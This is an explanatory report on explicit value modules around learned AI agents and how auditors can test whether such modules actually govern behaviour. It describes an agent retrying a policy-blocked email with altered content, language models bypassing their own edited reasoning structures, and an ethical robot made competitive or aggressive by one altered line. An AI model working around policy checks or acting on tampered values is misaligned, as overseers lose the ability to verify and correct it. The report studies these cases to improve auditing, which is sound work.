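# Explicit value modules around learned agents, and whether they make the agents easier to audit

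## What is an explicit value module, and what would make an agent easier to audit?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that reads a company's email, looks up records in its database and sends replies. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has taken in. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two functions. At each time step t, the agent updates an internal state b from its previous state and a new observation o, so that bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, oₜ), and then picks an action aₜ = π(bₜ), where π is the policy. A robot's internal state might hold a map, while a language model's holds the conversation so far.

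Programmers can write a policy by hand, as a table or a list of if-then rules, but a learned agent acquires its policy through training. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward whatever earns more reward over the long run. A language model learns mostly from text and becomes an agent once someone connects it to tools such as a browser or a payment service. In both cases the policy is spread across a very large number of trained weights, and nobody can tell just by reading them how the agent will weigh a customer's privacy against a faster answer. A learned agent with no separate part that holds its values is an end-to-end agent.

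An explicit value module is a distinct component that represents values or norms in a form people can read and edit, and that its designers intend to influence what the agent does. It might be a ranking of values, a set of moral rules, or a spending cap in a few lines of code. Jahn and colleagues object to a single policy that mixes goals and norms partly because nobody can inspect the grounds for its decisions. With a separate module, an inspector can read the values someone wrote down, but the agent may act on something else.

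In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. A network can estimate this quantity very well without representing anything about honesty or privacy. In this report, "values" means moral and social values unless the context makes the technical sense clear.

### Moor's implicit and explicit agents

The terms "implicit" and "explicit" go back to a 2006 article by the philosopher James Moor, which sorted machines by their relation to ethics. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates the scheme. Any machine whose actions have ethical consequences is an ethical impact agent, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and hands out the right sum. Explicit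 ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a resolution when principles conflict. The central difference, in Moor's terms, is that explicit agents act from ethics, while implicit agents merely act according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent is close to the idea of a value module, but Moor classifies agents by what they can do and leaves open how engineers build them. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor allowed that a machine might acquire its ethical insight by training a neural network. A language model that reasons well about moral conflicts could therefore be both an explicit ethical agent and an end-to-end agent. Conversely, Moor's usual example of an implicit agent is a cash machine, but its daily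 withdrawal limit may well be a number that the bank can read and change, which would make the limit a small explicit value module.

Moor also hedged the definition. He wrote that an explicit agent will "have, or at least act as if it had" general principles, and that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. "As if" is good enough for a philosopher asking whether robot ethics is a coherent project, but an auditor needs to know whether the agent actually has the principles. The label is also applied broadly in practice. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield counts his own robot as explicit, even though it cannot justify its choices afterwards and he calls it an ethical zombie. The robot simulates the consequences of each possible next action and chooses by hard-coded harm-minimisation rules. *Learning the Value Systems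 of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more recent term, "value-aware", for agents that have explicit representations of human values and can also reason about them.

### Where the module sits

Some value modules rank an agent's plans. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes one for a belief-desire-intention agent, which is programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans it has committed to. In the paper's example, a care robot must get an elderly user a meal. The programmer annotates each plan with its effect on the user's values. Eating the frozen meal adds 10 to health, eating toast subtracts 10, and choosing a pizza adds 20 to desire. A solver then picks a course of action using a weighted sum, in which a value's weight increases as its current satisfaction falls below a target.

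In that system, people wrote both the plans and the values. In newer designs, a trained model supplies the plans. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a language model generates a plan, a critic assesses it against a profile of seven values, and the language model revises it before the agent carries it out. Whether people or a model produce the plans, a module in this position can only choose among the plans it receives or send them back.

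Other modules, called governors, evaluate an action that another part of the agent has proposed, and may block or replace it. The governor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) builds a description of each action the agent attempts, including its type, arguments and context, and then queries a set of rules written in Datalog, a logic language for deriving facts from other facts. If the rules deny an outgoing email because of the data labels it carries, the email is not sent. A governor that only allows or denies actions does not rank the ones it allows, so an agent that always took the most intrusive permitted option would pass every check.

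The module can also be a layer inside the network. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) briefly describes the concept-bottleneck design, in which the network first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from them. People can alter a concept and see how the output changes. A value layer would have concepts such as "discloses personal data". The names are readable, but the network learns during training how to compute the number for each concept, and those numbers can encode more information than the names describe, a problem known as leakage.

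Designers can combine positions, as in the GRACE architecture proposed by Jahn and colleagues. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. Given that list, a decision-making module (the original learned agent, adapted) chooses an action, and a guard checks the choice before it takes effect.

### Four questions for an auditor

Auditability is how well an outsider can find out which values an agent acts on, check this against its conduct, and locate the cause of a fault. That is several jobs at once, and they come apart into four questions:

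1. Can people read the values?
2. Do those values cause the conduct?
3. Do all the relevant actions pass through the module?
4. Can an auditor trace a fault to its source and correct it?

An explicit value module is readable more or less by construction, but being explicit guarantees nothing else. For example, a program can load a file of values at startup and never use it again.

Research on neural networks already distinguishes between the information a network contains and the information it uses. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning*, causal mediation analysis, a family of methods that intervene on a network's internal parts, can separate the two. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) applies interventions of this general kind to language-model agents in navigation tasks and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It reports a dissociation between the agents' internal estimates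 of an action's value and the policy's decisions. "Value" here means expected payoff, as in reinforcement learning. Still, if an agent can represent an action's expected payoff without acting on it, there is no reason to assume that it will act on a representation of what is right.

Coverage is a separate question from whether a rule is readable or effective. Suppose a clearly written rule about personal data checks every email an agent sends and decides which ones leave. If the agent also has a tool for running code, that code can open a network connection and send out a customer file without the rule checking it. Security engineers call the missing property complete mediation. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists it among the obligations an agent system must meet: every route with side effects has to reach the shared gate before execution. An auditor can't verify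 this by reading the rule, and has to examine how the tools are connected.

Tracing faults depends on records, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of auditability on them. An auditor must be able to recover what the agent did and in what context, decide from the record whether it complied with a stated policy, identify who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends an email with human approval, but the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email and that the agent had retried with modified content. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent deliberately worked around the policy. The paper also proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant recorded steps contains, an auditor cannot determine from the record whether the agent complied,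 however many events it holds. In the paper's feasibility tests, checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

Nian and colleagues' definition and the four questions address different things. An end-to-end agent with no value module could satisfy all five of their conditions, because the policy under audit can be entirely outside the agent. If such an agent broke a rule, the auditor would know that it had and which component acted, but might not know what preference inside the network produced the action.

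A module can help here if the design keeps its outputs separate from those of the other components. When an overseer reports an impermissible action in GRACE, either the moral module computed the wrong list of permissible actions, or the decision-making module chose an action that wasn't on the list and the guard failed to stop it. Comparing the action with the stored list shows which happened, so the correction can go to the part at fault. So far, this argument rests on the design. Proof-of-concept implementations exist, but Jahn and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well the system takes in advice from real human overseers.

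### When does a module govern?

The questions about cause and coverage together define a stronger property, which is that the module governs the agent's behaviour. A module does this if editing it changes the agent's behaviour as the new content specifies, and if the agent's value-relevant choices do not depend on a path that bypasses the module. Both conditions can be tested.

In the editing test, an auditor changes only the module and checks whether the agent's conduct changes in the way the edit implies. The change has to match the edit, because deleting random lines from a configuration file will change what most software does, and this shows only that the software reads the file. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies the right standard to the written reasoning of language models. Each intervention has a known target answer, and the test counts flips to that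 answer, whereas earlier work often measured only a loss of performance.

In the holding-fixed test, an auditor leaves the module unchanged and varies something its content does not mention, such as by swapping the planner, retraining the network, or rewording the request. Some of the agent's conduct will change, as it should, but the agent fails if its privacy-relevant choices change in ways the module's content does not account for.

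Both tests are needed because an agent can pass either one and fail the other. An agent that always takes the most private option, whatever the module contains, passes the holding-fixed test but fails the editing test. The agent with the guarded email tool and the unguarded network connection passes the editing test, because edits to the rule change its emails as intended. It fails the holding-fixed test because the leak through the network connection depends only on the learned part. A single failure shows that a module does not fully govern the agent, but a pass covers only the variations the testers tried.

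Suppose a module scores each plan as (1 − w) × speed + w × privacy, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that anyone can read and edit.

| Plan | Speed | Privacy | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Suppose a planner proposes two plans, a fast one (A) and a private one (B). Plan A scores 9 − 7w and plan B scores 6 + 2w, so they tie at w = 1/3. The agent takes plan A below that weight and plan B above it. At w = 0.2, A scores 7.6 and B scores 6.4, while at w = 0.6, A scores 4.8 and B scores 7.2. For this pair of plans, the module passes the editing test perfectly.

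If a learned planner replaces this one and proposes only A and C, plan C scores 8 − 6w, so A leads by 1 − w. That lead is positive for every weight below 1, and the plans tie at w = 1. An auditor can read the weight, raise it from 0.2 to 0.6 or 0.99, and get plan A each time. The holding-fixed test also fails, because at w = 0.6 changing the planner moves the agent from a plan with privacy 8 to one with privacy 2, with the module unchanged. The planner determined the privacy outcome by leaving out B. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a planner trained on a reward for speed may seldom produce plans like B.

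Partial failures are harder to spot. If the second plan had speed 8 and privacy 3, it would beat A whenever w exceeded 1/2. An auditor who raised the weight would see the agent switch to the more private plan, as the module specifies, and might be satisfied, even though the switch gained only one point of privacy and B would have gained six. The scores can also be wrong. If a trained model estimates them and rates A's privacy at 9 when the true figure is 2, then at w = 0.6 plan A scores 9.0 and beats B. The auditor can read the weight, but nobody has checked the score it multiplies. So an auditor needs the list of plans the planner proposed, the scores each received, and some independent idea of which plans were possible.

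*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) reports an editing test on language models. The tasks are grading, fact-checking, table-reading and code-tracing, so the test bears on values only by analogy, but the setup is the same. The model first writes a readable intermediate structure, such as a true-or-false rubric for a chemistry answer, and then a decision. The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed function C gives the correct decision for any structure m; for the rubric, C adds up the weighted items. They then edited the structure to m*, kept the original input, and had the model decide again. One measure is the share of cases in which the model's first decision equals C(m). A stricter measure also requires the second decision to equal C(m*).

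Across twelve open models, the average gap between the two measures was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four datasets. In fact-checking, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but in only 49% of cases did they also agree after the checklist was edited. Comparing checklists with verdicts, without the edit, would have given only the higher figure. Even the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 74% to 16% on code-tracing, apparently because it could work out the answer from the code without the edited trace. Prompting models to prioritize the edited structure helped only slightly and inconsistently. The tests used open models with sampling off and, for the Qwen 3 family, the built-in reasoning mode off, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

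In the last step, the researchers had the model pass the structure to an external tool that computed C exactly, and they counted the tool's result as the decision. The gap nearly vanished, falling below three points in most configurations. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of computing C in context, and the code-tracing gap to active bypass. The tool removes both problems, so its success cannot show how much each contributed. Either way, the result supports having ordinary code compute the decision from the module rather than relying on a network to read the module and comply. Exact computation is not always enough, though, because the two-plan example used exact arithmetic from the start and the weight still had no effect once B was missing from the list.

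## How do belief-desire-intention agents use values, and what changes when parts of them are learned?

A classic belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has no trained parts. People write its plans and ordinary code chooses among them, so an auditor can trace a decision from the sensor reading to the action. This makes it a good baseline for seeing what an auditor loses when a trained model takes over one of the steps.

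Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents draw on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents whose conduct depends on what they believe, what they want and what they have settled on doing. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, traces the field to Bratman's 1987 work and to early programs such as the Procedural Reasoning System. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalized beliefs, desires and intentions in logic, but theory and programs still developed with little contact. Rao and Georgeff (1995) tried to bring them together in *BDI Agents*. The logics were hard to compute with, so working systems tended to store all three as data structures instead, as Rao (1996) explained. Rao responded with AgentSpeak(L), a programming language with a precise account of how its programs run. The data structures suit an auditor well,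 because a program's "belief" that the freezer is full is an entry the auditor can look up.

### One turn of the cycle

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the standard cycle, which can be illustrated with a care robot at midday. The robot first perceives its surroundings, in this case through a sensor that detects a meal in the freezer. It then revises its beliefs, replacing "freezer empty" with the new information. Next, it generates options, which might be serving lunch, recharging its battery and tidying the kitchen. A filter removes options that are unachievable or conflict with others, and the robot commits to the rest as its intentions. Finally, it executes a plan for an intention, and the cycle starts again.

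A plan for serving lunch could look like this in AgentSpeak style:

```
+!serve_lunch : in_freezer(meal) & awake(user)
    <- !defrost(meal); !cook(meal); bring(meal, user).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, and `+!` means that the agent has just adopted the goal that follows. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, which the agent checks against its beliefs. The part after the arrow is the body. In the body, exclamation marks post sub-goals, each of which needs its own plan, while `bring` is an action the robot carries out directly. If the user is asleep, this plan does not apply, and the agent looks for another one with the same trigger.

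The plan contains no values. Making toast achieves the goal of serving lunch as fully as making pizza does, so when several plans apply, the agent needs a way to choose between them. Cranefield and colleagues point out that programmers often determine this choice by the order of the plans in a file, or by a built-in criterion such as time. The order of the plans can therefore encode a preference for cheap food over healthy food, and an auditor who searches the program for "health" won't find it.

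Agiollo and Omicini define desires broadly enough to include values, but there is a good reason to keep the two separate. A robot can finish serving lunch, but it can never finish promoting health, which is relevant to many different goals. In Cranefield and colleagues' example, a person who is trying to lose weight eats cake on their birthday, but walks to the shop to buy it. Health is outweighed in the decision to eat the cake, yet it is still the reason for walking.

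### Choosing a meal by value

Cranefield and colleagues start from a goal-plan tree, in which each goal has alternative plans and each plan has the sub-goals it needs. The programmer annotates the tree for four values (desire, health, wealth and sustainability), and adding up the annotations along one path gives the effect of a complete course of action.

Choosing the local pizza adds 20 to desire, paying for it takes 20 from wealth, and eating it takes 5 from health. The robot's user can fetch it on foot in good weather, which adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, or otherwise by car, which adds 7 to sustainability. With a 50% chance of good weather, the expected effect on health is −5 + ½ × 4 = −3, and on sustainability it is ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5.

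Each value v also has a fixed target T(v) and a current state S(v). Plans raise or lower the state, and it decays over time if nothing promotes the value. The present importance of a value is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × max(T(v) − S(v), 0)²

where sal(v, g) is the salience of the value for the goal g, a number the designer supplies. A constraint solver looks for the course of action that leaves the smallest total importance once its effects are in. Because of the square, a value 40 points short of its target counts sixteen times as much as one 10 points short, and a surplus above the target counts for nothing. This is how the past comes in. After a week of sensible dinners, health is near its target and desire has decayed, so a pizza removes more of the total than another sensible dinner would.

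The table gives the totals when every target is 100 and every salience is 1. It lists effects and states in the order desire, health, wealth, sustainability. The agent chooses the option with the lowest total.

| Meal | Effects | State 50, 50, 50, 50 | State 110, 50, 80, 20 | State 20, 80, 110, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10, +10, −7, +15 | 7,674 | 6,554 | 6,225 |
| Toast | +5, −10, −1, +20 | 9,126 | 7,641 | 7,425 |
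| Local pizza | +20, −3, −20, +8.5 | 10,331 | 9,521 | 5,951 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20, −5, −10, −5 | 10,550 | 11,150 | 7,250 |

When every value is at 50, the frozen meal leaves shortfalls of 40, 40, 57 and 35, whose squares add up to 7,674. The agent chooses the frozen meal, as Cranefield and colleagues report for equally important values.

Their printed formula does not reproduce their main example. They report that in the state 110, 50, 80, 20 the solver chooses the local pizza, but the formula picks the frozen meal by a wide margin. Desire is already above its target in that state, so the pizza's 20 points don't count. The formula picks the local pizza if the same four numbers are assigned to the values in a different order, with desire at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50. A labelling error could explain this. Readers can find the discrepancy with a calculator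 because the values, the effects and the rule are all in print, but they would need the program to tell whether it or the text is wrong.

The reasons people give for a choice need the same checking. When wealth is somewhat more important and sustainability is not important at all, the multinational's pizza wins, and the paper attributes this to its cost saving. That pizza is cheaper than the local one, at 10 against 20. But the frozen meal costs only 7 and is healthier, so only desire can put the multinational's pizza ahead of it.

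The solver runs only for goals that the programmer has marked for value-based reasoning. For other goals, the agent picks plans in the usual way. If a chosen plan fails, the recovery step posts the goal again without the solver's choice attached, and any applicable plan may then run. So if the robot ruins the frozen meal, it may choose a replacement without regard to the values. An auditor who tested only cases where the first plan succeeded would miss this gap.

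### Norms that an agent may break

A rule such as "passengers must have a valid ticket" is a norm, and people sometimes break norms knowingly. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, build agents that can do the same. They first write the norm in five parts: whom it binds, whether it commands or forbids, what it requires, when it applies, and what happens otherwise. They then turn it into a goal with three plans. Simplified from their code for Jason, a widely used platform based on AgentSpeak, the ticket norm becomes:

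```
+!ticket_norm : passenger & best(violate) <- true.
+!ticket_norm : passenger & best(comply)  <- !buy_ticket.
+!ticket_norm : not passenger             <- true.
```

The body `true` means the agent does nothing further. An option is "best" if the agent prefers no other applicable option to it. The designer links this goal to the ordinary travel plan at a point where the agent can still comply, such as just before it goes to the station.

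The agent compares options using labels that the designer attaches to them, such as "fast" or "medium cost". Winikoff and colleagues call these labels valuings. In explanations of BDI agents, the term can also mean the resulting preference, when that preference is based on the agent's values. In their example, the agent prefers faster travel and, among equally fast options, the cheaper one. If the agent values sustainability, a sustainable option counts as one step faster, which puts the train level with the car.

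The ticket costs 1, the anticipated fine 1.5 and driving 2. The fine already allows for the chance that nobody checks. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it regards spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys it. With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, which is more than the fine, so the agent rides without one. Its choice changes at a factor of 1.5. If driving becomes cheaper than both the adjusted ticket and the fine, the agent takes the car, so the norm has changed its whole plan. An agent without the norm would also ride without a ticket, but nothing in its program would show that a rule existed.

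A governor that blocks forbidden actions would always stop the agent from travelling free. This agent can break the norm, so an auditor who reads only "must have a valid ticket" will mispredict it, and needs the costs and the factor as well. All of these are readable, but not every readable entry affects the agent's behavior. The plan for breaking the norm lists two consequences, the fine and a loss of reputation, while the printed preference rules compare only speed and cost. Deleting "reputation loss" would not change the agent's behavior, so that entry fails the editing test.

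The designer also has to find every place in the agent's plans where a norm matters and link the norm to it by hand. If a link is missing, the agent never considers the norm at that point. Prohibitions on a state of affairs, such as being on the train without a ticket, are even harder to handle, because standard BDI platforms do not look ahead to see where a plan will lead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead forbidding the action that leads to that state, so that an agent without a ticket must not board. They implemented the travel scenario and several variations, and left larger systems for future work.

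### Which steps are now learned

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 works that put machine learning into belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Sixty-two address planning and 46 address the representation of beliefs, with some counted under both. Only seven deal with belief revision, three with filtering intentions, and none with generating options. Half of the 98 use language models. The survey includes systems whose designers never mentioned BDI, provided their parts can be mapped onto the architecture, so some of the beliefs it counts are text files that the surveyors interpreted that way.

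When only perception is learned, an auditor can still read every later step. Suppose a classifier labels a sugary dessert as a vegetable dinner. The robot gives the dessert 10 points for health, the formula ranks it first, and each line of the log follows from the one before. An auditor can find the belief in the log but needs the original image to see that it is false. The remedy is to retrain or replace the classifier. Editing the values would not help, because the value rule was applied correctly to a false belief.

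*An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees, estimates from a smart building's sensors whether people were in a room. It passes each estimate, with a confidence score, to a hand-written Jason agent. The agent accepts confident estimates. When confidence is low, it uses hand-written inference plans or abstains, and it logs the plan, the time, the confidence and the state of the sensors. Over ten runs with degraded sensor data, the agent intervened 2,156 times and was right 1,636 times, about 76%. The log shows which route each decision took, but the system offers little protection against confident mistakes because the agent accepts those estimates without further checks.

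Beliefs stored as text cause a different problem. In a classic agent, the condition `awake(user)` either matches a stored belief or does not. Many newer agents store sentences, such as "she seemed tired and asked for some quiet", and a language model infers what follows from them, including whether that sentence rules out the lunch plan. The auditor can still read each belief, but no fixed rule connects beliefs to plans. Contradictions can also last longer, since in most of the seven works on belief revision, agents turn new observations into beliefs without resolving conflicts between them. Some designs leave the agent's knowledge in the language model's weights, so there is no list of beliefs to read.

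Learned components are less common for goals than the popularity of language-model agents might suggest. Agiollo and Omicini found no work that explicitly learns to generate options, possibly because designers do not trust models with that step. Trained models do represent goals, mostly as vectors inside a network, and a few recent systems use a language model to extract a goal from what the user types. But an agent that runs entirely on a trained model can generate and discard options in the same computation, leaving no record of what it rejected, so an auditor cannot tell whether it rejected the healthy meal or never considered it.

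Plan writing has shifted to trained models more than any other part of the agent. Of the 62 works on planning, 51 generate plans, mostly with language models and mostly as text. A hand-written plan stays the same from one run to the next, so people can test it, annotate it and recognise it in a log. A generated plan for the same goal may have different steps on the next run, or the same steps worded differently. Agiollo and Omicini add that textual plans are difficult to verify without another learned model.

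Using a language model to write plans also causes problems for the value module. Cranefield and colleagues' system builds its constraints from annotated plans before the agent starts, and the agent cannot update its plans while it runs. A plan that a language model writes during the run has no entry for health. If another model supplies the number, the solver does exact arithmetic on a guess. Asking the language model to write its plans in AgentSpeak would restore some of the structure, because a parser can reject malformed plans and a checker can search for forbidden steps, but it would not establish that 10 is the right number for health.

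In their survey, Agiollo and Omicini also make a broader complaint, that agent builders increasingly treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary because a trained model seems to manage without them. They call this eliminativism and credit the point to Ricci and colleagues. They think it does little harm in a simple system with a few agents but undermines the engineering of larger ones.

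The counterargument is that the old notions required a lot of manual work. Deconto and colleagues, who favour symbolic plans, acknowledge that such systems run into problems of scale and coverage when people must write and maintain every rule. Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues (2026), two of whom wrote the survey, concede much of this in *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems*. They describe rational agents as understandable by design but computationally inefficient and limited in real-world settings, and learned agents as fast and effective but opaque.

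Both sides have a case when it comes to auditing, and the vocabulary matters less than the complaint implies. Calling a vector inside a network a "desire" doesn't help an auditor read it. The classic agent was easier to audit because a belief was an entry, a plan was a fixed text, and code connected them by a known rule. A language model that drafts plans for people to review and annotate could keep those properties and still enlarge the plan library, but it would require a lot of reviewing.

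### When the value system is learned too

Annotations do not scale any better than plans, since somebody has to decide what a frozen meal is worth to health. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to learn such numbers, in two stages. The first learns what each value means in a given setting, as a function Rᵢ(s, a) that scores taking action a in state s. The second learns how much a particular agent cares about each value, as weights in the sum

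R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).

For the first stage, the data are pairs of action sequences. Each pair comes with a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first sequence serves the value:

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′))

Here A and A′ are the total scores of the two sequences, so equally good sequences give 0.5. Training adjusts a neural network's scores until they reproduce these numbers. The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The algorithm changes the weights until an agent pursuing the weighted sum would visit the same states and take the same actions there about as often as the observed agent does.

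The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise trades professionalism against "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The networks learned the meanings of the values from 10,000 comparisons per value in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in the driving one. The researchers then drew random pairs of action sequences and checked whether the learned value system ranked the same one higher as the true system did. The rankings matched more than 99% of the time in the firefighter simulation and at least 95% of the time in the driving one.

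The weights are less reliable. For the firefighters, they were within about 0.002 of the true values. But for one simulated driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the algorithm returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The routes chosen using these learned weights still matched the driver's exactly, apart from ties. Faster roads on this network also tend to use less fuel, so efficiency and sustainability are correlated, and many different weightings explain the same trips. An auditor who read the learned weights would wrongly conclude that the driver cares about sustainability.

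The mistake would matter on other roads. Suppose two routes are equally comfortable, but the first scores 1 point higher on efficiency and 4 points lower on sustainability. Under the true weights, the first route scores 0.67 higher overall. Under the learned weights, it scores lower than the second, since 0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145. Watching more trips on the old network would not reveal this, so an auditor would have to find or build a case in which efficiency and sustainability favour different routes.

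These error rates also come from favourable conditions. The researchers computed the comparisons from the true scores rather than asking people, and they fitted the weights to the simulated agents' complete policies rather than to a sample of their trips. Human judgements would be noisier. The method also assumes that everyone involved means roughly the same thing by each value.

Even if the value weights were perfect, an auditor could not read every part of such a module. In the firefighter simulation, a network with three hidden layers computes the score for professionalism. An auditor can see that an agent gives professionalism a weight of 0.6 without knowing what the network scores as professional in a given situation.

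## How can a separate moral module direct a learned agent?

People can keep moral rules readable by writing them in code or logic, outside the trained network. A separate program then applies the rules to whatever the rest of the agent proposes.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an early moral module for simulated military drones in 2009. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the controller that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Each of its rules has a plain description, a source such as the laws of war, an on-off switch and a logical condition. One prohibition applies when the drone has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

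The governor checks the prohibitions first. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless a rule of engagement requires it. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would cause the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even that damage would be too great for the target's military importance. In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it under the landmark rule and reported that rule as the reason.

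An auditor could read that rule in a minute. But whether the rule is triggered depends on the drone's perception system, and Arkin's group assumed such systems would eventually identify targets accurately enough.

### The ethical layer, and how one line corrupted it

Arkin's governor evaluates the actions that the controller proposes. The "ethical layer" in *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) can also add options of its own. This helps with the planner that never proposes the private plan, because the designer can ensure that certain options are always included. For example, a factory robot's layer could always include the option of stopping a person from approaching dangerous equipment, even if the controller never proposes it.

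The layer works in a loop. It generates candidate actions, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes against ethical rules, and overrides the controller if one option is clearly better. A further module would explain the choice to people, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not build it for their experiments. They used two Nao humanoid robots, with one standing in for a human. The score for where either of them ends up is

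q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres from a dangerous spot. Someone half a metre away scores 0.92, and someone on the spot scores 0.08. Normally the layer adds the robot's score to the human's. If the human is in danger or has given an order, only the human's score counts.

That rule and a threshold for intervening were enough to reproduce Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in four experiments. In one, the human stood still in a safe place and ordered the robot to go to the dangerous spot. Every option had the same score because none affected the human. The layer intervenes only when the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, so it did nothing and the robot obeyed. The simulation behind these choices was crude and assumed that the human would walk in a straight line towards whichever goal they were facing.

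Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, adapted the layer to a guessing game with two buttons. The robot knows which button earns a reward and the human does not. The robot can do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one. The layer scores each option with the same curve, but d is now the distance from the wrong button. The 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, also by Vanderelst and Winfield, gives the line of code that the experimenters changed:

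| Robot | Score of an option | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q for the human | Pointed out the right button if the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q for the robot | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human wanted |
| Aggressive | −q for the human | Pointed to the wrong button if the human headed for the right one |

This module passes the editing test because its owner can correct the robot's conduct by changing one line, but anyone else who gets access can change it too. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about unscrupulous manufacturers, users who can adjust the settings, and above all hackers who might alter a whole fleet of driverless cars. They concede that attackers can also hack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that those robots are much harder to turn into weapons, because explicit ethics concentrates control in a few rules. In 2016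 they advocated ethical robots backed by legislation, but by 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

The experiment does not quite support that conclusion. Changing one line had such a large effect because the layer generated the options, scored them and could force the robot to carry one out. A governor that can only veto actions cannot make a robot point at the wrong button unless another part of the agent proposes it. If corrupted, such a governor could still do serious harm by allowing bad proposals and blocking good ones, but the harm would be limited to what the rest of the agent proposes.

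Readability also helps defenders. An inspector who compares the layer with an approved copy will find the changed line and see what it does. Comparing a network's weights with an approved copy would reveal a change, but not its purpose. Designers should therefore control who can edit the module. In Arkin's design, changing a stored law of war requires two-key permission. Vanderelst and Winfield consider encryption and authentication, but doubt that either would stop a determined attacker.

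### Proving that an action is forbidden

The drones and the Nao robots ran on hand-programmed controllers. In 2021, Emery Neufeld and three colleagues designed a "normative supervisor" for reinforcement-learning agents. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) extended the supervisor from checking actions to shaping what an agent learns.

At each step, the supervisor translates the current state into facts, adds the norms, and passes everything to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules. The rules are in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic handles obligations, permissions and prohibitions. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion stands only if no exception or stronger rule defeats it. Neufeld illustrates the need for this with traffic law. Here is a simplified version, with rule 5 added to complete the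 example:

```
1. At a red light, do not proceed.
2. Turning right counts as proceeding.
3. Exception to 1: at a red light, you may turn right if it is safe.
4. Moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe.
5. A turn is safe unless another rule makes it unsafe.
```

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light with nothing nearby. Rule 1 forbids proceeding, and rule 2 extends the prohibition to right turns. But under rule 5 the turn counts as safe, so rule 3 applies and blocks the prohibition on turning right. The prover cannot show that a right turn is forbidden, so the car may turn. It may not drive straight, because the exception covers only right turns.

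If a cyclist is 0.8 metres from the car's path, rule 4 makes the turn unsafe, the exception no longer applies, and the prover derives that the car must not turn. An auditor can follow every step, and can also see, without running anything, that these rules would let the car pass a cyclist at 1.1 metres.

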